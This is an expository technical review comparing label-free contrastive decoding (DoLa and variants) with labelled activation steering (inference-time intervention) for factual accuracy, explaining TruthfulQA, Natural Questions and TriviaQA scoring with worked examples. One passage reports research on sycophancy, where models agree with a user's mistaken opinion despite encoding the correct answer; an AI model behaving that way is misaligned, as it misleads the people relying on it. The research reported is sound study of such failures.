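# Contrastive decoding without labels versus supervised truthfulness directions: transfer across factual question-answering datasets

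## What do the two methods change in a model, and what do the factual datasets test?

Contrastive decoding and activation steering change a language model's answers without retraining it. Researchers have tried both on models that give false answers to factual questions, sometimes even when the right answer seems to be present somewhere in the network. Contrastive decoding compares two next-token predictions and requires no examples labeled true or false, whereas activation steering for truthfulness usually starts from labeled answers. Labels take effort to collect and always come from a particular dataset, so it matters how much they help when the questions change. The tests need as much scrutiny as the methods, because "accuracy" can refer to measurements that have little in common.

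### From tokens to an answer

The models in question are transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models. A transformer reads text as tokens (words or fragments of words) and converts each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector then goes through a stack of layers. LLaMA-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model from Meta that much of the early work used, has 32 of them. Each layer reads the vector, computes something and adds the result back, so that the vector works like a running total; researchers call it the residual stream. Part of what a layer adds comes from its attention heads, small units that fetch information from other tokens in the text. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, write the contribution of the *H* heads in layer *l* as

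$$x_{l+1} = x_l + \sum_{h=1}^{H} Q_l^h \,\mathrm{Att}_l^h(P_l^h x_l)$$

*P* projects the vector into a much smaller space specific to one head, Att fetches information from other tokens, and *Q* maps the result back to full size. The equation omits the layer's other component, a feed-forward network. The numbers at these intermediate points are called hidden activations because they never appear in the output.

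After the last layer, a final map gives every token in the vocabulary a score. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Under greedy decoding, the program appends the most probable token to the text and repeats the computation. The probability of a complete answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it. Several of the tests below use only this product, without generating any text.

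### The gap between what a model encodes and what it answers

Both methods assume that a model may encode a correct answer that it does not give. Li and colleagues support this with evidence from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. They paired each question with its listed true and false answers, ran the resulting 5,918 pairs through LLaMA-7B and recorded the output of every attention head at the last token. For each head, they then trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the head's output whether an answer is true. Many probes did no better than the 50% expected from guessing, but the best one, on the 18th head of the 14th layer, classified 83.3% of the validation pairs correctly. Li and colleagues report a gap of about 40 percentage points between the accuracy of the probes and the accuracy of the model's own answers.

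The probe's score and the model's score are not quite comparable. The probe only has to label a finished answer true or false, so it would score 50% by guessing, while the model has to produce the answer itself and has no such baseline. The probe has also been trained on labelled examples of the same kind of question. The gap is therefore good evidence that some activations separate true from false answers to TruthfulQA questions, but much weaker evidence about how many wrong answers a small change to the activations would correct.

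"Knowing" may also be the wrong word. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, thought it would be hard to decide systematically whether a model really knows an answer, given the interpretability research of the time. Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Sharpness as Alerts*, call the notion of a model's "inner belief" debatable and judge answers against facts about the world instead.

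They also tested the premise in their own experiment, using LLaMA-2-chat-7B, a version of Meta's LLaMA 2 trained further to follow instructions. They gave it prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by" and used the model's own output map to convert the activations at the subject (here, Beats Music) in the 26th layer into token scores. They then checked whether the answer the model went on to give was among the 50 highest-scoring tokens. It was for 81% of correct answers and 24% of wrong ones. This fits the idea that good answers draw on something stored with the subject. But they checked only for the answer the model gave, so the results don't show how often the right answer was among the top 50 when the model gave a wrong one, and those are the cases either method would have to correct.

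### Where each method acts

Contrastive decoding changes the output probabilities without changing the activations. It compares a stronger and a weaker prediction of the next token and favours tokens that are more probable in the stronger prediction than in the weaker one. The weaker prediction can come from a smaller model. In *DoLa*, Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023) instead get it from the same model, by applying the output map to an earlier layer. In their example, the correct next word is "Olympia". Its probability rises in the higher layers, while the probability of the plausible but wrong "Seattle" stays similar through all the layers, so comparing late layers with early ones favours "Olympia".

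Activation steering acts earlier in the computation, adding a vector to the model's hidden activations while it generates text. Every later layer then works on the altered activations, which changes the output probabilities. In inference-time intervention (ITI), the method of Li and colleagues, the vector is a truthfulness direction, which points from the activations of false answers towards those of true ones. ITI adds it to a small set of attention heads at each new token, using 48 heads in the setting they chose for LLaMA-7B. A multiplier α, called the intervention strength, sets the size of the added vector.

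### What makes a model fail on each dataset

Neither method gives the model a document to consult, so most of the relevant tests are closed-book, a term Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020) introduced in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* for settings where the model receives only the question. They trained T5 models of several sizes to answer this way, and exact-match accuracy on the TriviaQA development set rose from 23.8% with 220 million parameters to 42.3% with 11 billion. *NanoKnow* (2026) reports the same upward trend on Natural Questions for a family of small models, and a further large increase when the model also receives a passage containing the answer. Many closed-book failures thus occur because the model lacks the relevant fact, and there is little reason to expect that reweighting its own predictions would fix them.

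TruthfulQA's 817 questions, in 38 categories that include health, law and conspiracies, target what Lin and colleagues call imitative falsehoods, which are false answers that a model is likely to give because people often write them. When asked "What happens if you smash a mirror?", the largest GPT-3 model answered with seven years of bad luck, while smaller versions gave duller and less false replies. Among the models of 2021, larger ones were generally less truthful. The largest GPT-Neo/J model was 17% less truthful than one 60 times smaller, although some later models were more truthful again at the largest sizes.

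To build TruthfulQA, Lin and colleagues wrote questions that some people would get wrong, tested them on the largest GPT-3 model and discarded those it consistently answered correctly. This left 437 questions, and they used what they had learned to write another 380 without testing them on the model. As a check, they changed one to three words per question, so that "Where did fortune cookies originate?" became a question about chocolate chip cookies. Larger models did better on these controls, which suggests that the misconceptions cause the failures, rather than the wording. A model may therefore give a popular falsehood even when the truth appeared many times in its training data, and both methods are meant to exploit this situation.

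Lin and colleagues intended TruthfulQA only as a test set, not as a source of examples for prompts or tuning. ITI, however, uses labels from TruthfulQA. Even when Li and colleagues score it on held-out questions, those questions are of the same kind as the ones that supplied the labels, so testing transfer requires other datasets.

Natural Questions consists of real Google search queries. To build it, Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues (*Natural Questions*) kept queries of eight words or more that several users had issued within a short time, filtered them for question-like forms, and showed annotators each one beside a Wikipedia page from the top five search results. One query, "what color was john wilkes booth's hair", has the short answer "jet-black". Nobody designed these questions to mislead, and a model fails on them mostly because the fact is obscure or the query is vague or tied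 to a date. The full corpus has over 300,000 questions, but the closed-book version described in *Pre-training Language Models with Deterministic Factual Knowledge* (2022) has 3,610 in its test set, the number Li and colleagues also give.

*TriviaQA* (Joshi, Choi and colleagues, 2017) contains about 95,000 question-answer pairs written by trivia enthusiasts and collected from 14 quiz websites. The questions tend to pack several clues into one sentence. For example, one asks which 1961 commando film was inspired by the Dodecanese Campaign of the Second World War (*The Guns of Navarone*). In a sample of 200, about 93% of the answers were titles of Wikipedia articles. The dataset therefore tests whether a model can recall a name, and common misconceptions play little part.

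Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018) built *HotpotQA* by showing crowd workers pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs and asking them to write questions that need both. For example, to answer when the singer and songwriter of Radiohead was born, one must first identify Thom Yorke and then find his birth date. Without the paragraphs, a model can fail because it lacks either fact or because it does not combine them.

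FACTOR has models score continuations of a passage instead of answering questions. *Generating Benchmarks for Factuality Evaluation of Language Models* (2023) presents a passage with four continuations, one factually correct and three false variants written by another model, InstructGPT. The model under test passes an item if it gives the true continuation the highest likelihood. Guessing would yield 25%, and the largest models in that paper reached 58% on passages from Wikipedia and 68% on news. HaluEval also includes false answers written to look plausible, and a model fails if it accepts them.

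### Scores that rank listed answers

TruthfulQA comes with true and false reference answers for each question, and its multiple-choice scores use only the probability the model gives each answer. For each question, MC1 is 1 if the answer marked as best has a higher probability than every false answer, and 0 otherwise. MC2 is the true answers' share of the total probability given to all the reference answers. MC3 is the fraction of true answers that have a higher probability than every false answer. Each score is then averaged over all questions.

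For example, a model might give a question's two true answers probabilities of 0.05 (the best answer) and 0.01, and its two false answers 0.03 and 0.01. MC1 is 1 because the best answer is more probable than both false ones. MC2 is 0.06 / 0.10 = 0.60. MC3 is 0.50 because only one of the two true answers is more probable than the stronger false answer. If that false answer's probability rose from 0.03 to 0.06, MC1 and MC3 would both drop to 0, while MC2 would fall to 0.46. Chuang and colleagues describe MC1 as "winner takes all" and find it more sensitive to fluctuations than the other two.

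A weakness of MC2 is that it can change even when the order of the answers does not. Squaring every probability in the first version of the example leaves MC1 and MC3 the same but raises MC2 from 0.60 to 0.72. Contrastive decoding replaces the original probabilities with scores on a new scale, so a large gain in MC2 with little movement in MC1 may come partly from the change of scale.

### Scores for written answers

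When the model writes its own answer to a TruthfulQA question, Lin and colleagues rate it for truth and for informativeness, each on a scale from 0 to 1. An answer counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false. "I have no comment" asserts nothing, so it gets 1.0 for truth, but it gets 0.1 for informativeness if the question has an answer. The main score, True\*Info, multiplies the two ratings for each answer and averages the products.

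| Answer to "What happens if you smash a mirror?" | Truth | Informativeness | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| I have no comment. | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| If you smash a mirror, you will have seven years of bad luck. | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.00 |
| The mirror will shatter into a million pieces. | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.90 |
| Average | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.33 |

The truth ratings in the table come from Lin and colleagues. The two informativeness ratings of 1.0 apply if a judge accepts the reply as a full answer. A model that declined every answerable question would be 100% truthful but have a True\*Info score of 10%.

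Models do learn to decline from their prompts. The standard prompt for TruthfulQA includes a nonsense question about the square root of a banana, with "I have no comment" as the reply. A second prompt tells the model to give this reply unless it is completely certain. With that prompt, the largest GPT-3 went from 20.4% true answers to 58.1%, but the share of answers both true and informative rose only from 18.2% to 21.4%. Nearly all of the apparent gain in truthfulness came from declining to answer. When any other method raises the percentage of true answers on TruthfulQA, the gain may have the same source.

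The score also depends on whether the averages are taken before or after multiplying. In the table, multiplying the two averages gives 0.44, while averaging the products gives 0.33. Chuang and colleagues report a real example in which LLaMA-33B's answers were 62.5% true and 69.0% informative. Those figures multiply to 43.1%, but the model's True\*Info was 31.7% because most of the uninformative answers were true. Li and colleagues describe the score as a product of the two, which fits either calculation, so small differences between papers are suspect.

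Most later work also replaces the human raters with GPT-judge, a GPT-3 model that Lin and colleagues trained on their own ratings. In their validation, its ratings matched human ratings on 90 to 96% of answers, though it did worse on long and qualified ones. People don't fully agree on what is true either, and Lin and colleagues estimate that readers would dispute 2 to 6% of their verdicts.

Natural Questions, TriviaQA and HotpotQA have short reference answers, and the usual scores compare strings. In the definitions of *SQuAD* (2016), exact match is the percentage of answers identical to one of the references, and F1 gives credit for overlapping words. Both ignore punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". With precision *P* as the share of the words in the answer that also occur in the reference, and recall *R* as the share of the words in the reference that also occur in the answer,

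$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

*BOS Summary* (2026) still uses the same F1 formula, which gives partial credit to near misses, including false ones. Suppose the reference answer is "The Guns of Navarone", which has three words once the article is removed. The reply "It was The Guns of Navarone" fails exact match but has a precision of 3/5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.75. The wrong answer "The Guns of Brixton" still gets an F1 of 0.67 because it shares two of the three words.

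Exact match errs in the other direction, by marking some correct answers wrong. Roberts and colleagues checked 150 answers to Natural Questions that the automatic procedure had marked wrong and found that only 62% were. In 20 cases the model had phrased a correct answer differently, as when it gave an actress's full name where the reference had "kate mulgrew". In another 20 the references were incomplete, and 17 questions had no definite answer without more context. TriviaQA reduces the problem by accepting Wikipedia's alternative names for an answer. Because of this bias, a method that only makes a model terser can raise exact match without making more of its answers correct.

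A last kind of score looks like exact match in a results table and is a different thing. To test ITI on Natural Questions and TriviaQA, Li and colleagues took the one true answer to each question, had GPT-4 write a false but plausible rival, and counted how often the model gave the true answer the higher probability. Unmodified LLaMA-7B scored 46.6% and 89.6%. Chen and colleagues had LLaMA-2-chat-7B write its answers to questions from the same two datasets and measured exact match, which came to 21.8% and 44.4%. The models differ, but the scales differ more. A coin toss earns 50% on a choice between two answers and practically nothing on exact match. (On Natural Questions, then, LLaMA-7B did slightly worse than a coin.)

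The two scores can also disagree about a single question. For example, the true answer might have a probability of 0.005, GPT-4's false answer 0.01, and another false answer 0.30. A method that raises the true answer to 0.02 makes the choice between the first two correct, but the model still writes the third.

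## How does contrastive decoding pick an answer without labelled examples?

Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022; not the group behind ITI) introduced contrastive decoding in *Contrastive Decoding* to help a model continue a news story or Wikipedia article without repeating itself or losing the topic. They judged the results by fluency and coherence. They observed that small models repeat themselves and wander off topic more than large ones do, so comparing the two might show which of a large model's predictions to distrust.

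### Subtracting a small model from a large one

At each step, both models read the same text and predict the next token. The score of a candidate token $x_t$, given the text so far $x_{<t}$, is

$$\log p_{\text{large}}(x_t \mid x_{<t}) - \log p_{\text{small}}(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

A difference of logarithms is the logarithm of a ratio, so the score measures how many times more probable the token is under the large model than under the small one. One pair in the paper was OPT-13B and OPT-125M, which is about a hundred times smaller. In one example, the large model tends to repeat "Hawaii" and "Honolulu" and gives the correct continuation, "1961", a probability of only 0.1. After the subtraction, "1961" still gets the highest score because its probability under the small model is so much lower, even though nobody has marked it as the right answer.

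Ratios go wrong at both ends of the scale. In the same example the nonsense token "NetMessage" has a probability of 3 × 10⁻⁹ under the large model and 8 × 10⁻¹⁴ under the small one. Both numbers are negligible, but their ratio is enormous, and the token gets the highest score of all, 10.6. Easy tokens have the opposite problem. After the fragment "unic", both models give "orn" a probability of about 0.99, so the difference is only 0.0006 and a bad continuation can beat it. The plausibility threshold τ handles both cases by admitting only tokens whose probability under the large model is at least a fixed fraction of the top token's:

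$$V = \{\, x_t : p_{\text{large}}(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \ge \tau \max_w p_{\text{large}}(w \mid x_{<t}) \,\}$$

Li, Holtzman and colleagues set τ to 0.1, and DoLa later kept that value.

The threshold also limits which errors the method can correct. If the top token has a probability above 1/(1 + τ), or about 0.91, all the other tokens together have less than a tenth of that probability, so none of them passes the threshold and the method must pick the top token, even if it is wrong. When the model is less confident, the method can pick the right token only if its probability is at least a tenth of the top token's.

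Li, Holtzman and colleagues recommend using the smallest model of the same family as the weaker model. Cruder n-gram models, which predict from counts of short word sequences, hurt the quality of the text because they make too many errors to reveal those of the large model. If the weaker prediction gives every token the same probability, the method subtracts the same constant from every score and is equivalent to ordinary decoding.

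The subtraction amplifies any difference between the two models, even one unrelated to knowledge. When Chuang and colleagues contrasted LLaMA-33B with the weaker LLaMA-7B on TruthfulQA, the share of "I have no comment" replies rose from 38.1% to 62.7%. They suspect that the larger model is better at following the prompt, which suggests this reply, and that the contrast amplified that skill.

### From two models to two layers

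DoLa, short for "decoding by contrasting layers", replaces the small model with an earlier layer of the large one. In a model with *N* layers, the ordinary prediction is $q_N$. With φ as the output map and $h^{(j)}$ as the vector that leaves layer *j*, the prediction of an earlier layer is

$$q_j(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(\phi(h_t^{(j)})\big)_{x_t}, \qquad j \in J$$

This needs no extra training, because the vectors change gradually from layer to layer. The set *J* contains the candidate layers. In LLaMA-7B these are the even-numbered layers in one half of the network, and a validation run determines which half. Layer 0 is the word embedding, the vector a token has before any layer processes it.

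The program next picks the candidate whose prediction differs most from the last layer's. Its measure of difference is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares each of two distributions with their average *m*:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(q_N \,\|\, q_j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_x q_N(x)\log\frac{q_N(x)}{m(x)} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_x q_j(x)\log\frac{q_j(x)}{m(x)}, \qquad m = \tfrac{1}{2}(q_N + q_j)$$

$$M = \arg\max_{j \in J}\ \mathrm{JSD}(q_N \,\|\, q_j)$$

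The divergence is 0 when the two predictions are identical and reaches ln 2, about 0.69, when they share no tokens. The program repeats the choice for every new token. Chuang and colleagues reason that a large divergence means the model changed its prediction a lot after layer *M*, and so had more chance to add factual knowledge that the earlier layers lacked.

The remaining steps copy the two-model method, with layer *M* in place of the small model. The score is the difference of log-probabilities for tokens that pass the threshold and minus infinity for the rest, and a softmax turns the scores back into probabilities:

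$$F(x_t) = \begin{cases} \log \dfrac{q_N(x_t)}{q_M(x_t)} & \text{if } q_N(x_t) \ge \tau \max_w q_N(w) \\[2mm] -\infty & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad\qquad \hat{p}(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \mathrm{softmax}(F)_{x_t}$$

The softmax exponentiates each score, which undoes the logarithm, so a token's new probability is its ratio $q_N/q_M$ divided by the sum of the ratios of all surviving tokens. When the model writes an answer, Chuang and colleagues also apply a repetition penalty of 1.2, because the contrast sometimes makes the model repeat earlier sentences.

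They leave out the last softmax only for the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, because the scores were better without it. For LLaMA-7B, contrastive decoding raises MC2 from 40.6% to 52.2% with the softmax and to 63.8% without it, so half of the reported gain comes from leaving it out. MC1 hardly changes (31.9% with the softmax, 32.2% without). Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, object that *F* is not a log-probability, and that summing it over an answer's tokens can favour or penalise long answers for their length alone.

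### A worked example

Take the prompt "The capital of Washington State is" and some invented probabilities. The last layer slightly prefers the wrong city:

| Token | Last layer | Early layer | Ratio | Result with τ = 0.1 | Result without threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seattle | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Olympia | 0.40 | 0.05 | 8 | 0.90 | 0.16 |
| Tacoma | 0.04 | 0.001 | 40 | discarded | 0.82 |

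The top probability is 0.50, so the cut-off is 0.05 and Tacoma falls just below it. Removing Tacoma leaves Olympia with 8/(8 + 0.91), or about 0.90. Without the cut-off, Tacoma would win easily (the last column divides the probability among these three tokens only), because its probability grows fortyfold between the two layers, even though it is still low in the last layer.

The program picks the candidate layer that diverges most from the last layer. If a later candidate layer gave the three cities probabilities of 0.52, 0.30 and 0.02, its divergence would be about 0.017, counting all other tokens as one. The early layer in the table has a divergence of 0.16, so the program picks that one. With the later layer, Olympia would still win, but with 0.58 instead of 0.90.

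Among the tokens that remain, the method picks the one whose probability has grown by the largest factor by the last layer. The last layer's probability has no separate effect on the choice. Picking tokens this way helps only if the probabilities of true answers grow by a larger factor than those of false ones.

### Evidence that facts arrive late

Chuang and colleagues support this premise with an example in which LLaMA-7B answers who was the first Nigerian to win the Nobel Prize, and when. For the tokens of "Wole Soyinka" and "1986", the divergence from the last layer's predictions was still very high in the upper layers. For function words such as "was" and "the", and for words copied from the question, the divergence was very small from the middle layers on. Predictions for these easier tokens had apparently stabilised by the middle layers, while those for the name and date were still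 changing near the end.

They then recorded which early layer differed most from the last for each token in about 3,250 examples from CoNLL-2003, a dataset in which annotators have marked the names of people, places and organisations. It was layer 0 for 76% of ordinary tokens. For tokens in names, it was layer 0 in 36% of cases and one of layers 20 to 30 in 59%. They admit that the count is somewhat noisy, because the model did not generate the text itself and may have predicted a name where none came, or failed to predict one that did.

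Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern with a different method in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*. Applying the output map directly to early layers can be unreliable, so they used a small trained correction for each layer. In Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3-8B, which both have 32 layers, determiners such as "the" first reached the top rank around layer 5 on average, while nouns, verbs and adjectives reached it closer to layer 20. The first token of a factual answer several tokens long reached it at about layer 25. Early layers mostly predict common words. In Pythia's first layer, the ten most frequent tokens made up over 75% of the top predictions, compared with about a third of the final predictions.

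This is good evidence that names and facts take more layers to predict than grammar does. But Gupta and colleagues restricted their main analysis of facts to questions the model answered correctly, and Chuang and colleagues did not separate true from false predictions in their count. If a wrong name such as "Seattle" also arrives late, its lateness can't help distinguish it from the correct answer, "Olympia".

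### A late change can go either way

Da Silva and colleagues tested this point on TruthfulQA by tracking the probabilities of the correct and incorrect answers through the layers of several models. Both probabilities stayed low, then rose sharply at the same layer. If the early layer in the invented worked example had given Seattle and Olympia 0.001 each, their ratios would be 500 and 400, and Seattle would keep the same lead as before. The example gives the right answer only because Seattle is already probable in the early layer, as it is in DoLa's own illustration.

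Late layers can also make the answer worse. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) gave models a series of classification examples with deliberately wrong labels and read off predictions layer by layer. Accuracy was about the same as with correct examples up to a certain depth, then fell as attention heads in late layers copied the false labels. In GPT-J, switching off everything after layer 16 raised average accuracy over 14 datasets from 37.4% to 47.7%. Contrasting with an early layer would tend to raise the false label's score here, because the late layers add that label.

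The signal for the correct answer can also weaken in late layers when a model is sycophantic, meaning that it agrees with a user's mistaken opinion. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) reports that in Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B this signal peaked before the last layer and then weakened; in Gemma the peak was 127% above the final level. The signal did not weaken in Llama-3.1-70B. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) describes a similar weakening when models count the letters in a word, mostly in the last two layers. None of these tasks is closed-book question answering, and a misleading prompt probably triggers different mechanisms from an obscure trivia question. Still, these results show that what a model adds in late layers is not always more likely to be true.

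A token's probability may grow in the late layers even when the model retrieved the fact earlier. *Layerwise Recall and the Geometry of Interwoven Knowledge in LLMs* (2025) found that numerical facts could be read from the activations of intermediate layers well before the corresponding tokens became probable. On this account, the last layers put into words what the model has already retrieved, and they would presumably do the same for a wrong fact.

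The premise fails in small models too. On GPT-2 Medium, with 335 million parameters, DoLa cut accuracy on the news part of FACTOR from 41.0% to 22.2%, slightly worse than guessing. Chuang and colleagues think models this small store too few facts for their layers to differ in a useful way. They also acknowledge that DoLa cannot correct misinformation a model learned in training.

### Is the early layer a useful opponent?

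The weaker prediction should be plausible but less factual, like the one that gives Seattle 0.55. But the divergence rule picks the prediction that differs most from the full model's, and a prediction with no content at all differs greatly from a confident one. Yu, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *PruneCD*, found that this happens in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On 1,000 TriviaQA prompts, they measured the entropy of the predictions, which is low when a few tokens have most of the probability and high when it is spread out. The full model averaged 1.37 and DoLa's early layer averaged 11.75, close to the 11.76 of a perfectly even spread over the vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. On average, the two predictions shared only 0.43 of their top 25 tokens.

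So the early layer in this model comes close to the limiting case described by Li, Holtzman and colleagues, in which the contrast subtracts a constant and leaves the order of the tokens alone. Newer models may be more prone to this in general. Wei, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*, compared intermediate predictions with final ones in eight models. In Llama2-7B the similarity rose early and smoothly, while in Llama-3-8B and several Qwen models it stayed low for most of the network and rose sharply near the end. They wanted to know whether a program could save time by stopping early, but the answer matters for DoLa as well. (OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B was an exception, with similar predictions at nearly every depth, which might leave a contrast too little to work with.)

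DoLa's choice of layer also varies less than one would expect from the algorithm. Yu and colleagues found that it consistently chose layer 16 when given the upper half of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and layer 0 when given the lower half, whether or not the next token carried a fact. Sakai, Kertkeidkachorn and Shirai (2026), in *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models*, found nearly the same pattern in LLaMA-7B, where DoLa chose layer 16 for over 80% of the tokens on TruthfulQA. If predictions approach the final one gradually from layer to layer, the layer whose prediction differs most from it will usually be the lowest one available.

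The position of the layer matters. When Chuang and colleagues picked layers at random, accuracy on FACTOR fell below that of ordinary decoding in the three larger LLaMA models, though it rose slightly in LLaMA-7B. But there is little evidence that the divergence rule finds, for each token, the layer where a fact enters.

### Other ways to build the contrast

Sakai and colleagues keep the rest of DoLa and replace the divergence rule. Their signal is attention, the set of weights that determines how much each earlier token contributes at the current position. They average these weights over the heads of a layer to get a distribution $a^l$ over the *t* tokens so far. One of their rules picks the layer whose attention differs most from the last layer's, again by Jensen-Shannon divergence. The other two use the entropy of the attention,

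$$H(a^l) = -\sum_{i=1}^{t} a^l(i)\log a^l(i)$$

and pick the layer where it is highest or lowest. Low entropy means that the layer concentrates on a few tokens, which may be the ones the answer depends on. In LLaMA-7B the lowest-entropy rule spread its choices over layers 22 to 30 and raised MC2 on TruthfulQA from DoLa's 56.5% to 62.8%, while MC1 slipped from 34.6% to 33.4%. For Mistral-7B all the rules, DoLa's included, came within 0.2 points of each other on every score. The gain in LLaMA-7B may therefore owe more to how the scores are spread than to better answers.

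PruneCD changes the opponent itself. Instead of stopping at an early layer, it skips a few layers in the middle and runs the rest of the network to the end, so that the weaker prediction still passes through the final layers. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct this gave an entropy of 2.27 and an overlap of 15.5 among the top 25 tokens, much closer to a plausible but less informed rival. Yu and colleagues also multiply the subtracted term by a factor λ, so that the score becomes

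$$\log q_{\text{full}}(x_t) - \lambda \log q_{\text{pruned}}(x_t)$$

PruneCD uses λ between 0.1 and 0.3 on Natural Questions and TriviaQA. With λ = 0.1 in the worked example, Olympia would beat Seattle by only 0.504 to 0.496. To decide which layers to skip, PruneCD removes one layer at a time and selects the layers whose removal lowers MC1 most on a validation split of TruthfulQA. This step needs answers labelled true or false, so only PruneCD's text generation is label-free.

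Other variants do not rely on a single contrasting layer. *Improve Decoding Factuality by Token-wise Cross Layer Entropy of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that no one layer suits all candidate tokens, because they change at different depths, and adjusts each token's probability based on how that token changes across layers. SLED, as *Decoding Uncertainty* (2025) describes it, compares the last layer with several earlier ones and uses the result to adjust the final scores by an approximate gradient step. Another method in the survey *Beyond Tokens* (2026) extrapolates the trend in token probabilities past the last layer, as if the network had more layers. All of these methods still assume that the direction of change across layers is related to truth.

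*Active Layer-Contrastive Decoding Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Model Generation* (2025) trains a policy to decide at each token whether to apply a contrast, rather than assuming that one always helps. The policy receives a reward of 1 for correctly applying a contrast and 2 for correctly leaving the token alone, with penalties of 1 for a needless contrast and 5 for a missed one. Training therefore requires labels that mark whether each token needs a contrast, unlike the labels used for steering, which mark answers as true or false.

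The best evidence that a contrastive shift can raise accuracy without identifying errors comes from models that answer questions about images. *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (2026) tested LLaVA-v1.5-7B on yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a picture. The shift did not separate invented objects from correct answers. Adding the same well-chosen constant to the score on every question gave 86.86% accuracy, better than ordinary decoding (85.49%) and all three contrastive methods tested. Nobody seems to have run the same check on DoLa with TruthfulQA.

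### Running cost

DoLa adds little computation because the model computes its early layers anyway. The extra work is applying the output map to each candidate layer and computing the divergences. Chuang and colleagues measured decoding times of 1.01 to 1.08 times the baseline. For LLaMA-7B, the time per token rose from 45.4 to 48.0 milliseconds, and for LLaMA-65B, from 321.6 to 324.9. The additional memory was about 1% of the model's size or less.

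Later tests found larger slowdowns. Sakai and colleagues found that DoLa slowed LLaMA-7B by a factor of 1.24. In tests by Yu and colleagues, it slowed Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 35.8 to 30.8 tokens per second, a factor of 1.16, while PruneCD reached 33.7 by running the full and pruned networks side by side. Hardware and code differ between these tests, but DoLa's slowdown was modest in all of them. In the two-model form, the overhead depends on the size of the second model. OPT-125M adds about 1% to the parameter count of OPT-13B, whereas LLaMA-7B adds more than half to that of LLaMA-13B.

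## How is a truthfulness direction built from labelled answers?

Unlike contrastive decoding, which gets its evidence about the right token from the model itself, activation steering uses answers that people have labelled true or false. These labels determine where in the network to intervene and in which direction. ITI is a simple version of activation steering, and most of the later methods below change one part of it.

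### From labels to attention heads

The labels come from TruthfulQA, which has an average of 3.2 true and 4.1 false reference answers per question. Li and colleagues run the resulting 5,918 question-answer pairs through the model and train one probe per attention head on the activations at the last token, by which point the model has processed the whole answer. LLaMA-7B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so they train 1,024 probes.

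Each probe has the form

$$p_\theta(x_l^h) = \mathrm{sigmoid}(\langle \theta, x_l^h \rangle)$$

The probe computes a weighted sum of the head's output $x_l^h$, using learned weights θ, and converts it into a probability that the answer is true. ITI trains the probes on four-fifths of the pairs and tests them on the rest, where the best probe reached 83.3% accuracy. It then modifies only the *K* heads with the most accurate probes.

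Li and colleagues also tried shifting every head, which gave LLaMA-7B a True\*Info of 35.4%, compared with 42.3% for selected heads. In another variant, they trained one probe on all the heads together and shifted only the individual numbers that the probe weighted most heavily. This produced more true answers than selecting heads (55.3% against 45.1%) but a lower True\*Info of 39.2%. It also made the model much worse at predicting ordinary web text. Cross-entropy rose from 2.16 to 4.01, which means the model gave the actual next token only about a sixth of its former probability, on geometric average.

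Selecting attention heads may work better on some architectures than others. *REAL* (2025) reports that ITI alone failed on Qwen and Llama-3.1 models. The paper gives the likely cause as grouped-query attention, in which several heads share the keys and values they use to look up earlier tokens.

### The direction and the size of the shift

The probes pick the heads, but in the final version of ITI they do not supply the direction. For each selected head, Li and colleagues average the activations of the true answers, average those of the false answers, and take the difference:

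$$\theta_l^h = \frac{\mu_{\text{true}} - \mu_{\text{false}}}{\lVert \mu_{\text{true}} - \mu_{\text{false}} \rVert}$$

The division makes the direction one unit long. The direction could also be taken from a probe's weights, which separate the two groups best, but these can point well away from the line between the two averages when activations vary more along some axes than others. Steering with the difference of means worked better in practice, so the direction that best predicts whether an answer is true may not be the best one for steering the model toward true answers.

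While the model writes, ITI adds the shift to the output of each selected head:

$$x_l^h \;\to\; x_l^h + \alpha\,\sigma_l^h\,\theta_l^h$$

Here $\sigma_l^h$ is the standard deviation of the head's activations along its own direction, so the same α works for heads with large and small activations. The program repeats the addition for every new token.

Li and colleagues have no theory that predicts the best *K* or α, so they tried a range of values using 81 questions, a tenth of the dataset. After weighing several scores, they settled on *K* = 48, which is fewer than 5% of the heads, and α = 15. ITI therefore uses labels to tune these settings, as well as to find directions and rank heads.

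### A two-dimensional example

Suppose that a head outputs only two numbers. Its average activation is (1.0, 0.5) for true answers and (0.4, −0.3) for false ones. The difference is (0.6, 0.8), which happens to have a length of exactly 1 and needs no rescaling. With a standard deviation of 0.1 along this direction and α = 15, the shift is

$$15 \times 0.1 \times (0.6,\ 0.8) = (0.9,\ 1.2)$$

An activation at the false average moves a distance of 1.5 to (1.3, 0.9), overshooting the true average, which was only 1.0 away. An activation already at the true average gets the same push and ends up at (1.9, 1.7).

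In a real head the overshoot is probably much greater. The true and false activations in the invented example are ten standard deviations apart, while those in LLaMA-7B's best head overlap heavily. If both groups followed bell curves of equal width, a probe accuracy of 83.3% would put their averages less than two standard deviations apart. An ITI shift of 15 standard deviations would then move a typical "false" activation many times the distance to a typical "true" one, far outside the range that the head normally produces.

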